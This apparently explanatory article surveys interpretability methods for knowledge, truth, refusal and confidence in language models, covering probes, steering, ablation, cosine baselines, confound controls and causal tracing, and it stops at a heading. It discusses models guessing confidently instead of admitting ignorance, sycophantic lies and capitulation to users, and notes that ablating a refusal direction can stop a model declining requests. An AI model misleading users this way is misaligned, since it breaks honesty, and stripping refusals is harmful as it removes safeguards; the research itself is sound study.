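# Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence as separable internal features of language models

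## The four notions and how they are looked for inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Interpretability researchers study the numbers the network computes along the way to try to explain what it writes. Those who study factual reliability use four notions: what a model knows, which statements it represents as true, when it refuses to answer, and how confident it is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines all four together. These notions may not correspond to four different things inside the network.

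The questions "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "Who wrote *The Salt Ledgers of Quellmouth*?" help define these terms. George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*. The second novel does not exist, so a model answering well would say that it knows of no such book.

A model knows who wrote *Middlemarch* if its weights, the numbers fixed in training, hold a link between title and author that some prompt can bring out. A model that gives the wrong name when the question is oddly worded still has the knowledge if it gives the right one when asked plainly. The model has no such link for the *Salt Ledgers*, but it has enough related information to make a plausible guess, such as that English harbour towns often end in "-mouth" and that titles of this form belong to historical fiction.

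*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses "truth" only for the factuality of a declarative sentence, and expressly excludes correct question answering, deception and compliance with instructions. The statement "Charles Dickens wrote *Middlemarch*" is therefore false, while the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" is neither true nor false. A model represents a statement as true if its internal numbers on that statement share something with those on other true statements and differ in that respect from those on false ones. A model instructed to answer wrongly may write that Dickens was the author while representing that statement as false. Researchers also look for a correctness signal, which is internal information about whether the model's own answer is or will be right. Such a signal could be present before the model has written any statement to judge.

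Refusal is a behaviour in which the model declines a request. It may do so because it lacks the answer (a knowledge refusal) or because the request is harmful or against policy (a safety refusal). Both kinds can begin with the same apology.

Confidence has two common meanings. Output confidence is how concentrated the model's probability is on the tokens it produces. For an answer *y* of *n* tokens to a question *x*, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

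$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Stated confidence is what the model reports, in words or as a number, when someone asks how sure it is. It can differ from the confidence calculated with the formula.

The four notions do not always occur together. Asked about the *Salt Ledgers*, a model may name a minor Victorian novelist and put 95% of its probability on the name, which is high confidence without knowledge. A billing assistant whose operator has told it to discuss only invoices may decline the *Middlemarch* question although its weights hold the answer. After training that rewards "I don't know" replies, a model may put nearly all its probability on those three words, so its output confidence is very high even though it has no answer. Probability can also be low when the model knows the answer. For example, it may split its probability evenly between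 "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans", the author's real name, while knowing who wrote the book.

### How often current models guess

The gap between not knowing and admitting it remains wide in some of the strongest models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI systems, launched a test of it on the argument that marking schemes with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the labs training them, to attempt every question. The current version puts 3,000 private open-answer questions to each model once, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its "hallucination rate", defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers only the questions that a model fails to get right:

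$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol to 55%. Both ran at maximum effort, a setting that governs how much a model reasons before it answers. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4% with high reasoning, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives as the highest setting available for it.

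These rates need some care, because each model fails on a different set of questions. A model that answers more questions correctly is left with fewer and probably harder ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most knowledgeable models on the test. Even so, a model that knows more does not always guess less. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, but its guessing rate was also higher, at 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the top accuracy, 79% at maximum effort, and a net score of 67. The net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which implies that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it did not get 21% right, its guessing rate was near 57%. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, is near the bottom of the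 same ranking and has a rate of 8%.

Guessing can also change while knowledge stays the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with the later ones, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Argon's rate on the old version was 15%.

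A guessing rate describes a model's output, and a high rate has at least two possible internal explanations. The model may have nothing inside it that marks *The Salt Ledgers of Quellmouth* as unfamiliar, or it may have something that does but has too little influence on the reply. Researchers need the model's internal numbers to tell these explanations apart, and the companies do not publish them for systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from open models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the models at the top of these rankings.

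### Activations, the residual stream and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position while it processes text. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the main list at each position has 4,096 numbers, and the text passes through 32 layers. Like nearly all current language models it is a transformer, a design in which each layer reads the running activation and adds to it:

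$$h_i^{l+1} = h_i^l + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the activation at token position *i* on entry to layer *l*. The term $a_i^l$ comes from the attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions. The term $m_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward step (the MLP), which processes each position separately. The running activation is called the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so information written early remains available until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score per token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

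Output confidence is thus easy to find because it sits at the end of the computation in a known format. Knowledge, truth and refusal have no assigned place, so researchers have to choose a layer and a token position to examine, and the choice affects what they find. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, take the activation over the punctuation mark that ends a statement, when the model has processed the whole claim.

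What they look for is usually a direction. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes a property of the text by moving that point along a particular line. Earlier work had often searched for single neurons that stood for concepts. A direction is more general, as it can combine many neurons, each with its own weight. On this view an activation is roughly a sum,

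$$h \approx c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where each $d_k$ is the direction of some property and $c_k$ is how strongly that property is present. One direction might carry "this is a book title" and another "this name is familiar".

The usual measure of whether two directions are the same is cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u^\top v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In spaces this large almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular: with 4,096 dimensions, chance values are typically around 0.016 either side of zero. A similarity of 0.2 is therefore well above that kind of chance and still very far from identity. (Real activations are not spread evenly through the space, so the fair baseline is often higher.)

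The hypothesis is a working assumption, and it can fail for a given property. A model might encode the property along several directions rather than one, or use one direction for books and another for cities.

### Finding and reading a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. A researcher collects activations on true statements about authorship and on false ones, takes the mean of each set, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, and computes the difference of means:

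$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Variation that is equal in both sets averages out, but any difference between the sets affects the resulting direction, whether intended or not. If every real title in a dataset is famous and every invented one contains a strange place name, the direction will mix familiarity with odd spelling. Careful studies therefore use matched pairs of prompts that share their wording and differ only in the factor under study.

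A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. The linear kind takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation *x* and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights θ can be the difference of means, or they can come from logistic regression, which adjusts them until the probe separates the labelled examples as well as it can. Marks and Tegmark point out that these two methods may disagree for purely geometric reasons. Suppose activations had only two numbers. Truth adds *t*, either +1 or −1, to the first number, so its direction is (1, 0). An unrelated property, such as how old-fashioned the wording is, adds a varying amount *f* to both numbers, so its direction is (1, 1). Every activation is then (*t* + *f*, *f*). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is truth's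 own direction. Logistic regression can separate the examples better by subtracting the second number from the first, which recovers *t* exactly, so its weights end up proportional to (1, −1). Those weights are ideal for reading truth but poor for changing it, because adding (1, −1) to an activation would raise truth by two units and also make the wording look less old-fashioned.

Marks and Tegmark keep θ as the candidate direction and correct only the classification formula, which becomes $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$, where Σ describes how the numbers vary together within each class. They use this version when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

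A probe that works on fresh examples shows that the activations contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that the model uses the information. For example, one could probably train an accurate probe for whether a title begins with the letter M, but it would have no bearing on how the model names George Eliot as the author of *Middlemarch*.

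### Changing the computation

To show use, researchers intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda\theta$$

The number λ sets the strength and the sign. If θ encodes truth and the model relies on it, then adding θ while the model reads "Charles Dickens wrote *Middlemarch*" should make it more likely to label the sentence TRUE. Marks and Tegmark measure such shifts against the gap that exists without steering. Let *D* be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements, and let the star mark the value after steering:

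$$\text{effect} = \frac{D^*_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

In an invented example, if true statements average 0.8 and false ones −0.6, and steering raises the false ones to 0.45, the effect is 1.05 / 1.4, or 0.75. A value of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the steered model labels false statements TRUE as strongly as it labels true ones.

Ablation takes something out. To ablate a direction *r*, researchers scale it to length one, written $\hat{r}$, and remove from each activation exactly the part that lies along it:

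$$\tilde{h} = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h$$

The product $\hat{r}^\top h$ measures how much of the direction the activation contains, and the subtraction reduces that amount to zero. Steering with a negative λ is cruder because it shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the property was there. Adding a refusal direction tests whether it is enough to produce refusal, for example by making a model decline the *Middlemarch* question. Ablating the direction tests whether refusal depends on it, by checking whether the model stops declining requests it would otherwise decline.

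In a third technique, patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies the activation at one layer and position from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. This does not require a direction. Repeating it over all layers and positions shows where in the model the detail affects the output.

Interventions with a large λ can push activations to places they never reach on ordinary text, and a model that then stops answering may simply be broken. Adding a random direction of the same length is a sensible control. If two directions are not perpendicular, moving the activation along one also moves it along the other, so steering one behaviour can unintentionally change another, which researchers call entanglement.

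All of these methods except patching start from a property that the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network, trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions out of a very large stock:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of *f*, so that only a few entries are active on any input. The columns of $W_d$ are the learned directions, or features. People name each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, but the name is a guess that needs testing by steering or ablation. A feature labelled "unknown book" might actually respond to any capitalised phrase.

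### Base and post-trained models

Developers train a model in stages, and researchers can examine its internals after each one. A base model has only learned to predict text. Given the question about the *Salt Ledgers*, it may continue with a name or with more quiz questions, since both often follow such a line in print. A post-trained model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and behave well. Du and colleagues distinguish models that have had only supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train on example replies, from "instruct" models that have gone through every stage. Because post-training starts from the base model's weights, researchers can compare a direction found in one version with its counterpart in the other, or add it to the other's activations to see whether it still has its effect.

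## What it would mean for two features to be separable

A researcher who calls two features of a model separate may mean any of at least five things. For knowledge and refusal they are:

1. Own probes. One probe accurately reads knowledge from the activations, and another accurately reads refusal.
2. Perpendicular directions. The direction for knowledge and the direction for refusal have a cosine similarity near 0.
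3. Independent control. Steering or ablating knowledge leaves refusals as they were, and steering or ablating refusal leaves knowledge as it was.
4. Failed transfer. A probe trained on knowledge does no better than chance at predicting refusal, and a probe trained on refusal does no better at predicting knowledge.
5. Selective training. Further training changes how often the model refuses without changing what it knows, or the reverse.

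An experiment can support one of these claims and leave the other four open. The least demanding claim is that each feature has its own probe. Someone could train one probe to detect true statements and another to detect false ones, and both would work, but they would detect the same feature. Their weights would be identical except for the sign, so their cosine would be −1, and steering up along one would be the same as steering down along the other.

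### Perpendicular directions with a causal link

Let *k* and *r* be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose that an early layer writes a knowledge signal *K* along *k*, which measures how strongly the model has recognised a book title. A later layer reads *K* and writes a refusal signal along *r*, equal to a default minus the knowledge signal:

$$R = R_0 - K, \qquad R_0 = 3$$

The model declines whenever *R* is above 0. *Middlemarch* gives *K* = 5, so *R* = −2 and the model answers. *The Salt Ledgers of Quellmouth* gives *K* = 1, so *R* = 2 and the model declines.

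The cosine between *k* and *r* is exactly 0, but adding 2.5 units of *k* to the activations on the *Salt Ledgers* question raises *K* to 3.5, lowers *R* to −0.5, and makes the model name an author for a book that does not exist. Adding *r* in the later layer makes the model decline more often but does not change *K*. Independent control therefore fails in only one direction, and a researcher who steered only refusal would miss the link.

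In the same toy model, other implications also fail. Perpendicular directions do not guarantee that a probe for one feature will fail to predict the other. *K* determines *R*, so a knowledge probe with its sign reversed predicts refusal without error. Whether training can change one feature without the other depends on what it alters. If it raises the default from 3 to 6, the model starts to decline the *Middlemarch* question even though *K* is still 5. If it teaches the model more authors, *K* rises on questions about them and the model refuses those questions less often.

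Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because a later layer's weights can read from one direction and write to the other. The cosine between the directions does not take those weights into account, so it cannot rule out such a link. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this interaction in open models including Gemma 2 2B. They constructed two perpendicular refusal directions and found that ablating either one still weakened the other in later layers. They call two directions representationally independent only if ablating each leaves the other as strongly present as before at every layer they check.

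Readings along perpendicular directions are not necessarily statistically independent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that neither perpendicularity nor independence implies the other. For example, if every activation has length one, a reading close to 1 along one direction forces the reading along any perpendicular direction to be close to 0, so one reading carries information about the other.

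### How confounds raise and lower a cosine

The directions in the toy model were given, but a real model's directions have to be estimated from data. The estimates can also reflect confounds, which are unintended differences between the two sets of prompts.

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for "this title is unfamiliar" and another for "this request is harmful". Let *a* and *b* be the model's own directions for these properties, and *t* its direction for prompt length, all three perpendicular unit vectors. In both datasets the positive prompts happen to be longer, and length contributes twice as much as the property under study. The researcher then finds *a* + 2*t* and *b* + 2*t*. Every product between different vectors is zero, which leaves only the shared length term:

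$$\cos(a+2t,\; b+2t) = \frac{4}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.8$$

Two unrelated features now look nearly identical. Matching the prompts for length would remove *t* from both estimates and bring the cosine to 0.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found something close to this in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They challenged two models' answers with bare doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a report that everyone else disagreed. For each type of challenge, they computed a direction that separates prompts with that challenge from prompts without one. The four directions had cosines of 0.66 to 0.88 with one another in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.64 to 0.84 in Llama-3.2-1B. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute much of this overlap to the length and format of the prompts, and the signal was clearest in the first layer or two, so the overlap may not reflect a common representation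 of being challenged.

Confounds can also hide a shared feature. Suppose a model has one truth direction *r* for statements of every kind. In a dataset about cities, the true statements also mention better-known places, which adds 2*u*. In a dataset about arithmetic, the true statements also contain smaller numbers, which adds 2*v*. With *r*, *u* and *v* perpendicular unit vectors, the only shared term is now *r* itself:

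$$\cos(r+2u,\; r+2v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.2$$

The researcher might report that the model has two nearly perpendicular kinds of truth. Transfer could mislead in the same way, because the city probe could work or fail on arithmetic with no change in the model. It works if the fame of places hardly varies among the arithmetic statements, but fails if fame varies widely for reasons unrelated to truth, because the 2*u* term then overwhelms the reading.

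If a confound is *c* times as strong as the feature, the directions measured for two unrelated features that share the confound have a cosine of $c^2/(1+c^2)$. Two directions measured for the same feature with unrelated confounds have a cosine of $1/(1+c^2)$. At *c* = 1 both equal 0.5, so a measured cosine of 0.5 could come from two features or from one, and telling which requires knowing how the data were built. This ambiguity is part of the disputes over how similar the directions for safety refusal and knowledge refusal are.

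*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows that failed transfer between probes doesn't prove that two features are separate. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. A direction that covers both lying to please and stating a falsehood therefore exists, even though training on one dataset didn't find it and the two would count as separate under the failed-transfer test.

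They then removed that general direction from the activations, trained again, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular by construction, yet each could be used to predict truth with high accuracy across all the datasets. After removing these general directions, they also found directions that worked in only one domain. So a model may have more than one truth feature even if a probe transfers across domains, and two directions with a cosine of 0 may carry the same information. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the general probe may itself be a weighted sum of several domain-specific directions, with no shared feature behind it. In a test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, steering along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along most domain-specific directions slightly increased it.

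Two directions can also have a low cosine and the same effect on behaviour. Some directions have little or no effect on later layers. If *n* is a unit vector with no effect at all, and *v* is a steering vector of length one perpendicular to it, then *v* and *v* + 3*n* have a cosine of only 0.32 and produce identical text. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested how far this matters in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For five traits, including truthfulness and politeness, they compared a difference of means with the axis along which the activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet automatic ratings of the trait in the steered texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The cosine of −0.54 raises some doubt about this result, because two vectors that point in partly opposite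 directions would also look equivalent if neither changed the text very much. Regardless, behaviour alone cannot identify which direction a model uses, because adding a direction that has no effect on later layers leaves the text unchanged.

### The cosine to expect by chance

How large a cosine is worth explaining? For random directions the calculation is short. All orientations are equally likely, so one can take the first direction as the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. That vector has length one, so its *d* squared coordinates sum to 1 and each averages 1/*d*. The coordinate itself averages zero, which gives

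$$\text{standard deviation of the cosine} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This gives the chance value of about 0.016 for *d* = 4,096. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and sets a threshold at three standard deviations, with fewer than 0.3% of random pairs falling beyond it. For *d* = 4,096, the threshold is 0.047. The cosines of 0.8 from the confounded datasets and 0.2 from the shared truth feature are both well above it. Passing this significance test therefore shows that two directions have something in common, but that may only be prompt length.

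The test is also too lenient, because it assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that in UniAR, a model that produces both images and text, two random text activations from the middle layers have an average cosine of 0.75, against a chance spread of 0.016. An offset shared by all activations would produce such a value, and a difference of means cancels a shared offset. Unequal variation survives the subtraction. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main axes, two directions drawn at random with those variances behave roughly as if the space had only

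$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

dimensions. In the data of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the activations had 8,192 numbers but fewer than 100 effective dimensions. With 100, the chance spread is about 0.1 rather than 0.011, and a cosine of 0.2 is only two standard deviations from zero.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters. It compared a direction in Qwen3-14B, meant to stop the model from agreeing with users' errors, with 320 random directions from each of three sources. Directions drawn uniformly had cosines with the original that spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.014. For random combinations of the eight axes along which activations varied most, the standard deviation was 0.338, close to the predicted $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.354$. Luo and colleagues made the third set from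 the original matched pairs by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which scrambles the labels. The cosines for this set had a standard deviation of 0.577, and a quarter of them were at least 0.5. These directions were still related to the original because the individual differences all had large components along the same line.

One remedy is to weight the cosine by how the data vary. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the activations,

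$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the data in question. Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances 9 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The plain cosine is 0, but the weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, because both readings depend mostly on the first number. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested whether each measure predicts how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another, using Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A straight line fitted to the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, compared with 6% to 72% for the plain cosine.

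The weighted measure therefore connects the geometric claim to the transfer claim, but it has limits. It requires labelled examples from the second dataset, and the fit drops to 79% when the reference direction is a difference of means, the kind most common in steering work. It also describes only what two probes detect, so it would not show on its own whether steering one feature changes the other.

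### Controls

Matched pairs of prompts remove confounds from the feature directions. To compare harm and familiarity, for example, a researcher needs prompts that are familiar and harmless, familiar and harmful, unfamiliar and harmless, and unfamiliar and harmful. Averaging the effect of harm over familiar and unfamiliar subjects keeps familiarity out of the harm direction, and the same procedure keeps harm out of the familiarity direction. If every harmful prompt in the data also concerns an obscure chemical, no later analysis can fully separate harm from unfamiliarity.

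Tests of behaviour also need matched cases. Luo and colleagues applied their steering direction in Qwen3-14B, and another in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, to 64 facts, each in one version where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. For all four combinations of model and measure, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, and for three of them it lowered the score when the user was right. Testing only mistaken users would have suggested a gain in truthfulness, but the full results fit a general tendency to contradict the user.

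Random directions, the usual control for steering, are a weak test. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, Luo and colleagues scaled each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. Uniformly random directions still produced 26.5% of the original direction's effect on average. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original, more than 70 degrees away from it, produced 73%. The original had a larger effect than all 320 uniformly random directions, which shows that the effect depends on direction, but a great many other directions would have passed the same test. The original missed the preset standard against the directions with scrambled signs, because four of the 320 had a larger effect. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the original. These figures concern one behaviour at one layer of one model.

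#### Held-out data and the search for a capitulation direction

Researchers need to test a direction on examples they didn't use to find it. An activation has thousands of numbers, while a study may have only dozens of examples. With so few examples, a difference of means can separate the training data under almost any labelling, even a random one, because each example contributes to the average used to score it.

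Aamir and Bin Adil designed their protocol with this danger in mind. They were looking for a direction that marks capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer after a user objects. When a user objected to a correct answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of conversations and Llama-3.2-1B in 43.1%. They asked whether the activation at the last token before the second reply already indicated what the model would do.

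For each trivia question on which a model gave in to some challenges and resisted others, they subtracted the average activation for resisting from the average for giving in. They then averaged these differences over questions to get a direction. Subtracting within each question keeps its topic out of the direction. They scored each conversation with a direction computed only from other questions, because conversations about the same question share most of their text. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times with labels shuffled within each question, to see what scores meaningless labels produce. As a positive control, they ran it on a property that the activations certainly contain, which is whether the prompt includes a challenge. They set the threshold for success in advance at an AUROC of 0.70.

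| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the training data | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Best score on held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model scored close to 0.70. Qwen's score is just above the shuffled-label baseline, and the difference may be due to chance because this is the best score from 28 layers. The usual shortcut of scoring on the training data can be misleading. In an earlier pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the score was 0.81 on the training data but 0.53 on held-out questions.

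The result rules out a single direction strong enough to matter in practice at that token position in two very small models. Capitulation might still be readable from other components, from several directions at once, or in larger models, and Aamir and Bin Adil leave these possibilities open.

Overfitting can make features look separable when they aren't. A direction fitted mostly to noise is nearly perpendicular to most other directions, its probe fails to predict any other property, and steering along it changes little. A researcher who compared the pilot's capitulation direction with a truth direction might well have found a low cosine and concluded that the model represents giving in separately from truth. A low cosine is therefore evidence of separability only if both directions have been shown to work on held-out data. It also helps to compute each direction twice, from separate halves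 of the data. If the two estimates of one feature have a cosine of only 0.3, a cosine of 0.2 between that feature and another is very little evidence that the two are separate.

To claim independent control of two features is to claim that changing one does not affect the other. If a test on 50 questions shows no change in accuracy when refusal is steered, it may have been too small to detect one. Luo and colleagues recommend planting an effect of known size and checking that the test detects it before treating a null result as evidence.

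#### A classifier that sees only the prompt

A probe can pass all of these checks and still detect a property of the text rather than a state of the model. For example, a probe for whether the model knows the author might respond to how famous the title is. Training a second classifier on the prompt text alone shows how much of the probe's success the text can explain.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied this control to experiments that had seemed to show that models can access their own internal states. In one, Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's activations on short sentences along a chosen direction and labelled each sentence by the result. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored well above chance, which looked like awareness of its own activations. But when the direction was the main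 axis of variation in the activations, a linear classifier usually did as well as the model or better. The classifier's only input was the average of the token embeddings, the fixed numbers assigned to each token before any layer processes the text.

Other directions in that experiment came from a probe trained to detect whether a sentence described a moral violation, so a model could have succeeded by judging the sentences themselves. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. This still produces a definite direction in the activations, but it has no meaning that someone could guess from reading the sentences. Accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the most common label, in both Llama-3.1-8B and the 70-billion-parameter version.

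They also re-examined a study of conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt, such as a prompt that gives evidence that Rome is the capital of France. The labels recorded how strongly each answer was present inside the model. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted their own labels with 42% to 54% accuracy across four comparisons. A classifier given only the embeddings of the two names, here "France" and "Rome", reached 50% to 57%. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 42% or 57%, depending on the comparison, so neither the models nor the classifier did well. The models showed no advantage over the classifier, even though the labels described their own internal states.

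*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in methods that use a second model to describe activations in words. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, the better of two such methods averaged 64% with activations from Llama-3.1-8B, as did the model given only the original text. For Ministral-8B, the figures were 61% with activations and 68% with only the text.

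The control is informative only when the prompt-only classifier is simple. A model's activations are a function of its prompt, so a powerful enough classifier could predict any of them from the text, if necessary by running a copy of the model. Even when a simple classifier succeeds, the model may still have the feature. Whether a request is harmful, for example, is a fact about its text that a model may also represent. The classifier's success casts doubt only on the narrower claim that a probe detects something about this particular model, such as whether it can name the author of *Middlemarch*. Steering does not settle that claim, because a representation of the title's fame could also influence the reply. A more direct test uses questions that one model can answer and another cannot. Both models receive the same text, so a probe that tracks the difference must be detecting more than the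 prompt.

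## Knowledge: stored facts, recognised names and answers the model does not give

A probe that tests whether a model knows who wrote *Middlemarch* could be detecting any of three things. The weights may hold a link between the title and George Eliot. The activations may contain a signal that the title is familiar, with or without the author's name. Or the model's internal state may rank "George Eliot" above every other candidate even though the model writes a different name. Researchers call all three knowledge but use a different method to detect each.

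### Tracing a stored fact

Much of the search for stored facts has concentrated on the feed-forward layers (MLPs). With some details left out, such a layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, f(W_{\text{up}}^\top x) = \sum_i f(k_i^\top x)\, v_i$$

where the $k_i$ are the columns of $W_{\text{up}}$, the $v_i$ are the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$, and *f* is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed reading this as a memory. Each key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the incoming activation, and the stronger the response, the more of the value $v_i$ the layer adds to the residual stream. A layer could thus respond to "Middlemarch" and add something that later raises the probability of "Eliot".

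Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out which layers matter for a given fact. It is a form of patching that uses a clean copy and a damaged copy of one statement. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", which should continue with "Seattle", it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean statement and save every activation.
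2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The model now has little idea which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.

The amount by which the third run raises the probability of the right answer over the second is the indirect effect of that activation:

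$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, the indirect effect would be 0.461, which is half of the drop caused by the noise.

Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for every layer and position, and averaged the indirect effects over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single activation at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected. When they restored only the MLP outputs at the subject's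 last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

An early activation might have a large effect merely because it encodes which landmark the sentence is about, before the model retrieves the fact itself. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored activations while holding the MLPs at that position to their outputs from the noisy run. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. This is consistent with the middle MLPs turning the identity of the subject into facts about it, and attention in later layers copying those facts to the end of the sentence. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results in Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of blocking the MLPs and blocking attention differ most in layers 3 to 10.

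Meng and colleagues also tested the memory idea by rewriting a fact. Their editing method, ROME, takes the activation inside one MLP that identifies the subject as a key $k_*$, and computes a value $v_*$ that would make the model give a new answer. It then changes the weights to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and *C* serves to keep the disturbance to other keys small. After such edits GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8% of 10,000 test cases.

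### What tracing leaves open

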